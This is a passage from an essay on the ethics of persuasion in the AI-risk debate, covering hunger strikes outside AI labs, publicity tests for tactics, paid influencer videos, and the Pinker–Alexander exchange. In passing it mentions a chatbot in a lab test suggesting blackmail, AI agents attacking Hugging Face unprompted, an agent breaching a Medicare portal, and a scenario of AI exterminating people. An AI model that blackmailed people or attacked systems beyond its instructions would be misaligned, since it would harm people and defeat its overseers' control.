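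The second premise fits these strikers less well than someone who has sworn to eat nothing until he wins. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. Callender has announced that he will stop if his health gets bad enough, so Anthropic can expect him to survive whatever it does. Fasting is still dangerous, and he could misjudge his limits, but he isn't threatening to die unless the company meets his demands.

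Even a striker's readiness to die adds very little to the case for his largest demand. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, one more death hardly changes the case for stopping. If the danger is negligible and AI will cure diseases, one death is not a good enough reason to stop. So a company that halted all its research to save one striker would be giving his life far more weight than it deserved. But the warning would require much less of Anthropic, and a company that was already undecided about it might reasonably let concern for a man's health decide the question.

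### What a costly act is evidence of

Going hungry for weeks is what economists call a costly signal, an act that is much harder for someone who doesn't mean it. Suppose a passer-by thinks there is an even chance that Callender expects a catastrophe, and that someone who expects one is 20 times as likely to fast like this as someone who is pretending. Seeing him fast should move her odds from even to 20 to 1, making her about 95% sure that he means it.

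She learns far less about AI. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks that someone like Callender would be 1.2 times as likely to be convinced of the danger if it were real as if it were not. Even if she were certain of his conviction, her odds would rise only from 1 to 9 to 1.2 to 9:

1.2 / (1.2 + 9) ≈ 12%.

The figure of 1.2 is invented, but the real one should be low for anyone who formed their view from the same public evidence as everyone else. It could be higher for an engineer who had seen unpublished test results. The first premise of the charge is therefore slightly too strong, because the strike is some evidence about AI, though too little to matter much.

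A hunger strike may matter more to people who suspect that nobody believes the warnings, perhaps because they think talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Someone who fasts outside a company is not trying to sell its products. He could have other motives, such as impressing fellow activists, and one critic of Reichstadter's strike suspected that hunger strikes partly serve to show loyalty to the movement.

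### Getting a hearing

A striker can also say that the fast is meant to get people to listen, not to prove anything, and that the arguments then have to persuade them. On this view, the fast is like banging on a neighbour's door to warn of a fire, where the noise gets attention but isn't evidence of the fire.

The AI strikes have had some success of this kind. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered Reichstadter's and Trazzi's fasts. Callender said he had talked to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic. But none of this shows that anyone changed their mind about AI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* notes that Reichstadter's strike failed to win a pause, and he was protesting outside the same building again in March 2026.

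Climate activists have got further with politicians. In 2021, two weeks into a hunger strike in Berlin, the three leading candidates for chancellor jointly called the strikers and offered them a private meeting after the election if they ended the strike at once. The strikers, two of whom had by then been in hospital, refused, saying this was the "opposite" of what they had demanded, according to Euronews (2021). A striker who wants only a hearing has a reason to stop once offered one on fair terms. These strikers could say that a private talk after the vote was no use to them because they wanted voters to hear the answers. If they had also turned down a public debate, it would have been hard to believe they were fasting to be heard.

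A fast that demands a statement of belief is harder to defend. Inside Climate News' *A German Climate Activist Won't End His Hunger Strike* describes Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick, who had eaten nothing for 85 days and said he would not eat until the German government acknowledged how severe the climate crisis was. He may have been right about the climate, but his hunger could only pressure the chancellor to say so, without giving him a reason to believe it. Callender also demands a statement, a warning label telling Anthropic's roughly 250 million users that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic could make that statement without claiming anything it doesn't believe, because, as TechSpot points out, it had already warned investors of this in the prospectus for its share sale.

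### A defence developed for prisoners

In *Fragility as Strength* (2022), the political theorist Guy Aitchison defends hunger strikes as a way for people who suffer serious injustice and have no effective political voice to make themselves heard. Prisoners are the clearest case. A prisoner can't march or hold a press conference, and the authorities may read his letters. He can still refuse to eat, and since the state is holding him, it can't easily deny responsibility for his health.

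In *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2024), the philosopher Candice Delmas defends prisoners who go on hunger strike, and her defence does not depend on strikes being purely persuasive. People can have a right to put pressure on others, even coercive pressure. Workers exert such pressure when they refuse to work until their employer pays them more. If Delmas is right, critics who object that a hunger strike is coercive also need to explain why this striker had no right to coerce this target.

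The defence fits prisoners well, as a recent British case shows. Umer Khalid, a 22-year-old activist with the group Palestine Action, refused food for 17 days, and water for the last three, while in prison awaiting trial. He stopped in January 2026 after the prison's governor agreed to meet him and doctors told him he would probably die within a day without treatment. Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK* reports that he then received letters and clothes the prison had withheld, and that restrictions on his visitors ended. The governor had caused some of the problems Khalid complained about and could fix them quickly.

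Callender, by contrast, can post online, join marches and ask Californians to ring their governor, and he has done all three. Nobody is holding him, and Anthropic has no special duty to keep him alive. He can't coerce the company in the strict sense, because it is free to ignore him, as it ignored Reichstadter for 30 days.

He could answer that people can be free to speak and still have no say. Nobody outside Anthropic votes on what it builds, and people outside the US can't vote for the American politicians who might stop it. Trazzi complained in September 2026 that even the industry's leaders had asked the US government for regulation and been turned down. If AI could kill everyone, billions of people face a danger they did not choose. Reichstadter told Futurism that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

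This is a serious complaint about democracy, but it gives free citizens only part of the prisoner's defence. Someone who has spoken and failed to persuade the majority has had a voice, even if he is right and the majority is about to get everyone killed. People who want the opposite can also make the same complaint. Suppose a woman with a fatal disease starves herself outside Congress because she thinks a pause in AI would delay a cure, while Callender starves himself beside her in support of a pause. She too can say that nobody asked her and that her life is at stake. If Congress gave in to whoever held out longer, its decision would depend on their stamina, which has nothing to do with AI. This objection would not apply if both fasts only persuaded legislators to read the best arguments on each side.

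### Gandhi's distinction

Mohandas Gandhi, who fasted many times for political causes, thought some fasts were extortion. He wrote in 1924 that a person may fast only against someone who loves him, "not to extort rights but to reform him". His example was a son who fasts because his father drinks. The father loves his son and already half knows that he should stop, so the fast appeals to a moral view they already share. Gandhi said he would not fast to reform General Dyer, the British officer responsible for the Amritsar massacre, who regarded him as an enemy and could at most have given in without changing his views.

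Gandhi found it hard to keep his fasts from becoming coercive. In 1932 he fasted against a plan to let the people then called untouchables elect some representatives separately from other Hindus. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had argued for the plan but gave it up in exchange for reserved seats. He did so because he risked being blamed for Gandhi's death, not because he had been persuaded, and he later condemned the fast bitterly. Gandhi himself came to regard his 1939 fast at Rajkot as coercive, because while fasting he had asked the British viceroy to make the local ruler keep a promise.

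A striker who chooses Anthropic because its staff care about safety has some claim to be fasting in the way Gandhi approved of. Amodei has called for a slower pace, and many employees have signed a letter asking for the means to slow down. Although they are not Callender's family, they share his fear. Fasting outside a company whose staff thought the danger was imaginary would be more like fasting against Dyer.

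But people who share a fear can still disagree about what to do. A father who drinks usually knows that the remedy is to drink less. Amodei may be as frightened as Callender and still believe that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and make a catastrophe more likely. Demanding that he stop anyway asks him to act against his conscience as well as his interests, so Gandhi's standard would rule it out unless the striker can first persuade him that he is mistaken. The demand for a warning label asks Anthropic to act on something it has already said. Trazzi's demand also appeals to a belief its target may share, since Trazzi thought a conditional promise to halt was reasonable given Hassabis's public statements about safety.

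Targeting the most conscientious company also has a practical drawback. If hunger strikes worked by appealing to conscience, they would slow the companies that worry most about safety and let those that worry least go ahead. Trazzi's demand avoids this too, because no company would have to stop until all did. Callender says that if Anthropic agrees to the warning, he will take the same demand to OpenAI, which would at least spread the burden.

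### Disagreement among people who share the fear

Many people who expect an AI catastrophe dislike the strikes, mostly for practical reasons. Critics in online discussions of the 2025 fasts argued that companies would not give in to a few outsiders, and that people can't learn from a fast why the strikers are right. Someone who doesn't already think AI development is an emergency may conclude that the people who do are strange. These critics hardly worry that the strikes are blackmail, because they don't expect the strikes to force anyone to do anything.

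*Action is better than inaction* is a forum post whose full title includes advice to activists to think about their "theory of change for more than five minutes". One commenter thought the strikes might not work but was not convinced that they did harm. The movement needs researchers and lobbyists, who have to eat to do their work, but a few people may be better suited to fasting than to either job. The commenter challenged critics to say what these particular strikers should be doing instead, and added that the strikers should not risk their lives and didn't seem to be doing so. That condition is sensible, but a safer fast is also weaker evidence of conviction and puts less pressure on the company.

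A fast on a public pavement need not break any law, so PauseAI's rule against civil disobedience doesn't by itself forbid one. But an organisation that wants to look moderate may still not want to be associated with it. Pho sees a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates describe and their openness to drastic measures. The gap does not show that they are insincere, because a person can think the world is in danger and also think that starving herself would not help.

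Strikers also have to consider who might copy them. Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's. When Dazed asked whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, Trazzi replied, "That's the goal," and added that things might become more drastic as people grew desperate. A fast endangers only the person fasting, unlike the attack on Sam Altman's home. But Trazzi had two doctors to tell him when to stop, and a frightened teenager who copied him alone might have none.

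## Whether a tactic could survive being made public

A hunger strike puts pressure on a company only if people know about it. By contrast, viewers who learned of the hidden tone in the bedtime advertisement would probably discount their unease. A publicity test is a moral check on whether a tactic would still work, or whether anyone could still defend it, if its audience knew about it.

### From Kant to nudges

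Kant proposed such a test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. If a ruler's plan would fail once announced because everyone would resist it, Kant thought they would probably resist because the plan threatened them all with injustice. He also saw that passing the test doesn't show a plan is just, since a ruler strong enough to ignore all resistance can announce an unjust plan and still carry it out.

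In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required a society's basic principles to be public, so citizens choose them knowing that everyone will know them. Sissela Bok applied the idea to individual lies in *Lying* (1978). Because liars tend to judge their own excuses too generously, she asked whether a lie could be justified to reasonable people, including those who take the deceived person's point of view. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied the test to nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding anything. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

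These writers suggest different tests. Kant's argument suggests asking whether the tactic would still work if the audience knew about it. Bok's suggests asking whether the audience, on reflection, would agree to being influenced in this way. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether the advocate could justify the tactic in public.

The result of the defence test depends on who hears the defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, told a gathering of creators in Berkeley how he had rescued a video that flopped. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He was open about this with people who wanted to learn how to do the same. Viewers who clicked because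 of the word "murder" would be harder to convince that the change was acceptable.

A campaign that inflates someone's fear can still pass the acceptance test, because she may now think the danger justified it. Her approval counts for more if she has first heard the best arguments against the campaign's claims.

### Open pressure and secret parties

The effectiveness test can miss a lot of manipulation that works through peer pressure. Suppose a student society tells a member that her friends will think less of her if she doesn't sign a petition for a pause, and adds that it is telling her this to make her sign. Knowing exactly what the society is doing doesn't make her friends' disapproval any less unpleasant, so the tactic still works, and on the pressure account it is still manipulative. The society might even defend it proudly. Only the acceptance test is likely to flag it as manipulative,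 because she may well say that she doesn't want to settle her views on AI that way.

The effectiveness test also condemns some innocent tactics. For example, friends planning a surprise party might tell a woman they are taking her to a quiet dinner. The plan would fail if they told her the truth, but most people would be glad of the party and would not have been wronged.

A defender of the test could apply it to surprise parties in general instead of to a particular party. Surprise parties still work even though everyone knows that friends sometimes lie about birthdays. But this version of the test is too permissive, because it would also allow exaggeration in advertising, which still works even though everyone knows that advertisers do it.

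### Nudges that people know about

Experiments suggest that a tactic can still work after people are told about it, even when it has little to do with giving them reasons. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a goal already selected, either comfort or prolonging life. The researchers told some people about the preselection beforehand. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The preselected option still influenced both groups.

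In a 2018 study, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues gave 287 people €10 each and let them contribute some of it to reducing carbon emissions. For most participants, the form already showed a contribution of €8, which raised the amount they gave. Telling people that this default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both made no significant difference to their contributions. But with about 57 people in each of the five groups, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

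Floor Kroese and colleagues tried something similar in three snack shops at Dutch railway stations in 2016. Two of the shops moved healthy food to the till, and one of those put up a sign explaining why. Both sold more healthy food, and the sign did not reduce the effect. The study covered only three shops, and customers may not have read the sign.

Mary Steffel and colleagues reported in 2016 that people judged defaults more ethical when they were openly disclosed, but that disclosure did not weaken the defaults' influence. People may not mind being steered, or they may mind but be unable to correct for it. Getting people to articulate their own preferences did more to weaken the influence, which supports the second explanation and suggests that people can struggle to resist an influence even when it is disclosed.

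The wording of a risk may work in the same way. An advocate can tell an audience that she says "a 10% chance of catastrophe" because it sounds worse than "a 90% chance of avoiding one", and the first phrase may still frighten them more. Some defenders of nudges reply that every speaker has to choose some wording, and that even one who gives both figures must put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a job candidate on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. Likewise, the advocate can't avoid choosing an order, but she is still responsible if she chooses one to frighten people.

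### Paid videos about AI

Groups that warn about AI pay online creators because few people watch the groups' own videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the YouTube channel of the British nonprofit ControlAI drew a total of just over 8,000 views on its videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

The Future of Life Institute runs a funding programme of this kind, the *Digital Media Accelerator*. The institute says it supports creators who can explain issues such as loss of control in ways their audiences understand, and that it is especially keen on those who will keep returning to the subject. It requires all of them to disclose the support. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about the industry's "race-to-replace", about harms and incidents, and about how people could lose control of AI. A creator could treat any of these subjects fairly, but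 the list doesn't include whether the danger is exaggerated.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described a more restrictive offer in September 2026. She said a funder wanted to pay her for a video on AI risk that would include set sentences and references. Nothing shows that this funder was the Future of Life Institute, whose programme description mentions no required wording.

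Hossenfelder also cited a $5,000 offer from the pro-AI side. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, drawing on a WIRED investigation, reports that marketing agencies offered influencers that amount per TikTok video in a campaign funded by Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to an industry-backed political fund. The videos were to present Chinese progress in AI as a threat. In the suggested script, the influencer says she has just found out how hard China is trying to overtake the United States, and that China could get hold of her children's data if it succeeds.

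The headline of IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls this campaign secret, which is partly right. An earlier Instagram post was labeled as advertising but did not name the client. The Insider found that the post's text had since changed to mention Build American AI.

Other posts seem to have had no label. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers whom a marketing company had likely paid to share articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry or opposed regulation, and only three were cautious. The evidence is indirect, because the investigation inferred the payments mainly from tracking links, and its publisher is a watchdog critical of AI companies. If the investigation is right, most of these influencers hid the payment and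 any instructions that came with it.

### Disclosing the script as well as the payment

YouTube requires creators to declare commercial relationships. YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* explains that ticking one box, which covers both sponsorships and endorsements, puts a label at the start of the video. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines an endorsement as a message that reflects the creator's own opinions or experience, and a sponsorship as a video that a company has at least partly financed. A viewer who sees only the label knows that someone paid, but not whether the creator believes what she is saying.

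ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Green later told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who knew about the payment could still have assumed that Green shared ControlAI's fear.

Suppose a science presenter named Nadia accepts an offer like the one Hossenfelder described. Her viewers trust her because she usually reads the research and makes up her own mind. If she reads out a sentence that the funder wrote, they will trust it as if it were her own conclusion. Viewers who see a payment label learn that she had a motive to agree, but they won't learn that the judgement may not be hers unless she also discloses the script.

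Disclosing where a creator's words came from would stop viewers from counting one source several times. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* describes a campaign that reached over 2.5 million views through five creators. If five creators in such a campaign read out the same sentence, labels saying they were paid would not show that the sentence came from one source, since each creator might have been paid and still have formed her own view.

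The references the funder chose matter as much as the sentences it wrote. Viewers can look up a paper that Nadia cites, but they can't see the papers that the funder left off its list. If she says that the funder chose the papers, viewers at least know to look for others. If the funder were ControlAI, for example, she could say in about ten seconds, "ControlAI paid for this video, wrote the next two sentences and picked the three papers below. I agree with the first sentence and I'm not sure about the second."

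Disclosing that a campaign paid for a video would probably make the video less persuasive. In 2020 Martin Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers on sponsored content and found that disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and of the source's credibility. Those studies mostly concerned ordinary products, but distrust could easily extend to a cause. Viewers might distrust even sound evidence because a campaign paid for the video, so the video becoming less persuasive doesn't prove that it relied on a trick.

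If the funder would still pay Nadia after she announced who wrote the sentences, it mainly wants access to her audience, but if it would withdraw the offer, it was probably paying for the impression that she had reached its conclusion by herself. The $5,000 script about China also depends on concealment, because an influencer can't keep saying that she has "just found out" something once her viewers know that an agency sent her the line.

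### The tactics compared

The table applies the three tests to typical cases of each tactic. "Works" means the tactic would keep most of its effect if the audience knew what the advocate was doing and why.

| Tactic | Works if disclosed? | Would the audience accept it? | Could the advocate defend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Mostly | If they think the fear fits the danger | Yes, if the figures keep their conditions | Knowing that a warning aims to frighten doesn't make the danger smaller |
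| Children | Mostly | If it leaves parents room to weigh objections | Yes, unless a child is there to deter replies | Parents know they love their children, but may not notice what the appeal leaves out |
| Grief | Less well if it presupposes the loss | If the speaker gives her real estimate | Yes for a candid mourner, less so for organisers who pick her for her tears | Disclosure makes listeners ask whether the loss has happened |
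| Repetition | Probably | As a reminder, but not as a way to make a claim feel true | Only as a reminder | Warnings seem to do little to stop familiar claims from feeling truer |
| Message testing | Depends on the winning message | If the test checked understanding | Yes, if the campaign publishes what it measured | A clear explanation survives disclosure better than a vague word that scored well |
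| Moral reframing | Yes for Neil, less well for Victor | Yes for Neil, no for Victor | Yes for Neil, no for Victor | Only Victor needs the congregation to be wrong about his faith |
| Open letters | Yes for clear claims, less well for vague ones | If signatories and readers understand the same thing | Yes, if organisers correct exaggerated headlines | A vague text loses force once readers learn how much its signatories disagree |
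| Hunger strikes | Yes | The public may, but the company probably won't | More easily for a hearing than for a large concession | The pressure depends on publicity |

Some campaigners already plan to disclose part of what they do. In Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, the French group CeSIA proposes to compare different ways of presenting AI risk and to report the results. Critics could then see whether the most successful version was clearer or only more alarming, provided CeSIA measured more than views and comments.

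When a tactic fails the effectiveness test, it helps to ask what the audience would learn from disclosure. Victor's congregation would learn that he doesn't share their faith, which affects how far they should trust his conclusion. The woman who thinks she is going to a quiet dinner would learn only that there is a party. A hunger striker easily passes the effectiveness test, but that doesn't settle whether he is entitled to put pressure on the company.

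A message can also pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose the leaflet about Hugging Face came with a note saying who wrote it, who paid for it and how frightened they hoped readers would be. Ruth and Daniel might agree that its writers had been completely open, but Daniel would still think it left the people living on the street far too frightened.

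## Reassurance, ridicule and dismissal

Suppose Daniel answers the leaflet with one of his own, which puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand, gives his reasons and leaves his neighbours calm. Their calm is fitting if the danger is too small to be worth fearing, but not if it is greater than they now think.

Daniel's leaflet informs his neighbours if he is right about AI, just as a doctor informs a worried man when she tells him that the lump on his arm is harmless. But if Ruth is right, the leaflet has taken away a fear they needed, and Daniel has misled them as badly as he thinks the first leaflet did. He would still have the excuse that he believed what he wrote, unlike an executive who privately shared Ruth's estimate and handed out the same leaflet to protect his company.

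Reassurance about extinction can also make people complacent about other AI risks. A reader who learns that AI probably won't exterminate humanity may stop worrying about criminals using it to design a virus. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and prominent critic of AI doom, tries to prevent this mistake. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

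### Predictions that failed

Sceptics point out that many past predictions of technological doom have never come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and suggests that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". In *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites smaller panics, such as the fear that elevators cause brain fever.

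Such a record is evidence if it could have turned out otherwise. Suppose Hannah wonders whether people who predict technological disasters are good forecasters, who are right 30% of the time, or poor ones, who are right 1% of the time. She thinks the two equally likely. She then looks up ten independent predictions of famine and finds that all ten failed. The chance of ten failures is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 if the forecasters are good, and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if they are poor.

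The record is about 32 times as likely if they are poor, so she should now be 97% sure that they are.

Now suppose all ten predictions were of human extinction. If any had come true, Hannah would not be alive to look them up. Anyone able to check will find ten failures, whether the forecasters are good or poor, so the record seems to give her no evidence of their skill.

That conclusion may be too strong. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a woman who lived through the Cuban missile crisis might take her survival as some evidence that nuclear war was less likely than she had feared. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer. And the problem affects only predictions of extinction, because people who had permanently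 lost control to machines could still be alive to notice it.

Failed predictions of lesser disasters are therefore better evidence, and they count for more if the forecasters reasoned as people who fear AI do now. The fear that elevators would cause brain fever has little in common with the fear that AI agents will escape their limits. The fear of industrial war that spread after 1918 is a closer match, because it too extrapolated from a technology that kept improving, in that case weapons. Palladium credits some of the people who held it with foreseeing that aircraft would bomb cities. They also helped create the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. When people act on a warning, their actions may be part of the reason the disaster doesn't happen.

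The failures are a good reason to start with a low estimate of AI risk, but not to ignore the case for it. Palladium says people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately, and Ng says he feels an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind.

### Missing steps and present harms

Another sceptical argument is that the story from a clever machine to a dead species has too many unproven steps. Pinker complained in 2023, in a comment that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, that people worried about AI add "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic supports him. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole has a chance of

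0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

But a catastrophe might happen in more than one way. If there were ten independent routes to it, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happened would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A sceptic could be right to dismiss each route to catastrophe as very unlikely and still underestimate the total probability. Advocates have to show that the routes exist and that each deserves a probability of even 1%.

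Advocates who describe a mechanism in detail also risk looking ridiculous. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with that passage as an example of what he finds hard to believe. Sceptics can reasonably ask for a mechanism that is both specific and likely, but it would be unfair to call every general warning vague and every specific one preposterous, because that would rule out any warning.

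The argument from present harms is that concern about extinction draws attention away from them. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, says that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that the labs' fixation on a "machine god" makes that danger worse. If attention to extinction does leave hospitals and government websites less secure, that is a strong reason to talk about extinction less, but not a reason to think it unlikely. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* adds that people ought to dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, but an uncertain forecast can be too low as well as too high.

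Some reassurance doesn't address the risk people are worried about. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. AI might, for example, help design a vaccine against every dangerous virus. That possibility counts against a ban. But a technology that is likely to save many lives can still have a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the substitution gives readers no reason to feel calmer about extinction.

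### Labels, motives and ridicule

The word "doomer" is sometimes harmless shorthand. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, uses it for himself. But it covers both someone who puts the risk at 10%, as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey did, and someone who is certain of extinction. A listener may picture only the second. The word can also spread blame to everyone it covers. According to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Anyone who uses the label can check whether their sentence still seems fair when they replace "doomers" with "people who think there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe".

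People can also explain why others hold a belief instead of answering it. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng lists incentives for frightening people about AI, such as burdening competitors with regulation, impressing investors and getting attention. He adds that people who win praise for a mild warning may make stronger ones, then feel bound to stay consistent. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, traces the fear to films. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" and likens it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow.

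These explanations can weaken testimony. If someone would warn of catastrophe for the fame, whether or not one was likely, his warning is not evidence that one is likely. But it isn't evidence against one either, so a listener should return to the estimate she had before she heard him. If he also gave an argument, his motive doesn't affect whether it is sound. Ng makes a similar point at the end of his letter, writing that other people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments on substance matter most. Readers may still remember the five incentives better than this qualification.

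Philip Ball makes a related move when he writes that the real counter-argument to the warnings "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He objects that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". This is a good reason not to trust insiders too readily, but readers who want to judge the likelihood of extinction will still need some discussion of probabilities.

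Ridicule sometimes contains an argument. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues published a spoof paper arguing that machines could never be larger than people, because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. They were mocking the claim that machines can't be more intelligent than people because intelligence has many dimensions too. A reader can work out the argument from the joke and dispute it, for instance by replying that we can measure a ship's size but have no such measure of intelligence.

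Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* offers less to dispute. It assures readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". Coxon and Hubinger were warning about more capable systems that may come within a decade, so the joke makes their claim look silly by swapping it for another. It also makes agreeing with them more embarrassing, which is manipulation on the pressure account if the embarrassment is meant to persuade. The article then claims that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly don't want anyone to slow AI down. Readers can check that claim, and it fits badly with employees having signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier.

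The slogan "AI is just a tool" can compress an argument. Hammers have no goals, so if AI is like a hammer, the only danger comes from the people who use it. A listener can see that this argument depends on AI being like a hammer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to are a reason to doubt that it is. But "just" also suggests that tools are safe, which doesn't follow, because a nuclear weapon is a tool too.

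### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He stood by his view that most of the scenarios are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is not attacking a person.

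One of Pinker's main arguments is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He had made the same objection in emails that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also thinks people who fear superintelligence confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate.

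Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however the word is defined, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also quoted Pinker's skepticism about earlier models, including a 2023 remark that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly.

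Alexander has the stronger argument here. If past failures count against people who predict doom, they should also count against people who predict that progress will stall. But his evidence is about ability, and doesn't show that an able machine would want power or could manage without slow experiments. Even if either man is wrong about intelligence, he isn't manipulating anyone, because he gives reasons that readers can check.

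Alexander's other complaint does concern manipulation. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. If Pinker did this, he gave readers bad reasons for ignoring an argument and made it socially riskier to take the argument seriously. Pinker answered that his main contribution had been arguments. That could be true even if he had also shared some insults, so settling the matter requires reading the posts. In his 2023 comment, which gives Alexander some support, Pinker wrote that the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Unlike the habit, the membership has no bearing on whether they are right.

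Pinker's November article also contains a misleading passage. He writes that Alexander hasn't given dates for extinction, "but the year 2027—that's about six weeks from now" was the authors' most likely year. A reader could easily conclude that they expected everyone to die in 2027. They thought that was the year AI was most likely to reach general human-level ability, and the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his article puts the killing in mid-2030. He does say that the authors' median dates were later, which makes the passage a little less misleading.

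By the same standard, some of Alexander's rhetoric is worse. He wrote that he had not proposed the debate to seek truth, that he thought Pinker's writing "dishonorable", and that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and "watch you squirm". The tone is half joking and he hides nothing, so this is not manipulation on the covert-influence account. But an audience that watches a man squirm mostly learns how well he copes with humiliation, and may take that for a sign of whether he is right. Pinker's objection that debates "engage the psychology of dominance" fits this plan. Alexander then quoted the failed predictions in writing, which was much fairer because Pinker had eight weeks to think before he published his long answer.

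In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, Alexander (2026) answered the charge that warnings about AI catastrophe are marketing. He pointed out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that over half of 1,580 surveyed researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Both are good evidence that the fear did not start as a sales pitch. But he left out the survey's low response rate, which matters because he used the survey to show what unaffiliated experts think.

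Speculation about motives in this dispute began before the exchange. Haggstrom (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recommended an essay by Phil Torres, who studies existential risk. Torres told readers to comb Pinker's book for errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed", a phrase quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Checking a book for errors is useful, but the word "perhaps" lets Torres suggest dishonesty without having to show it.

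### Political advertising

Companies and investors who want fewer restrictions on AI also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, meaning it can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists a New York Times report that, in autumn 2026, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation.

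One of the group's targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. An affiliate of Leading the Future ran an advertisement about his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for US immigration enforcement. Bores said he had left the company over that work.

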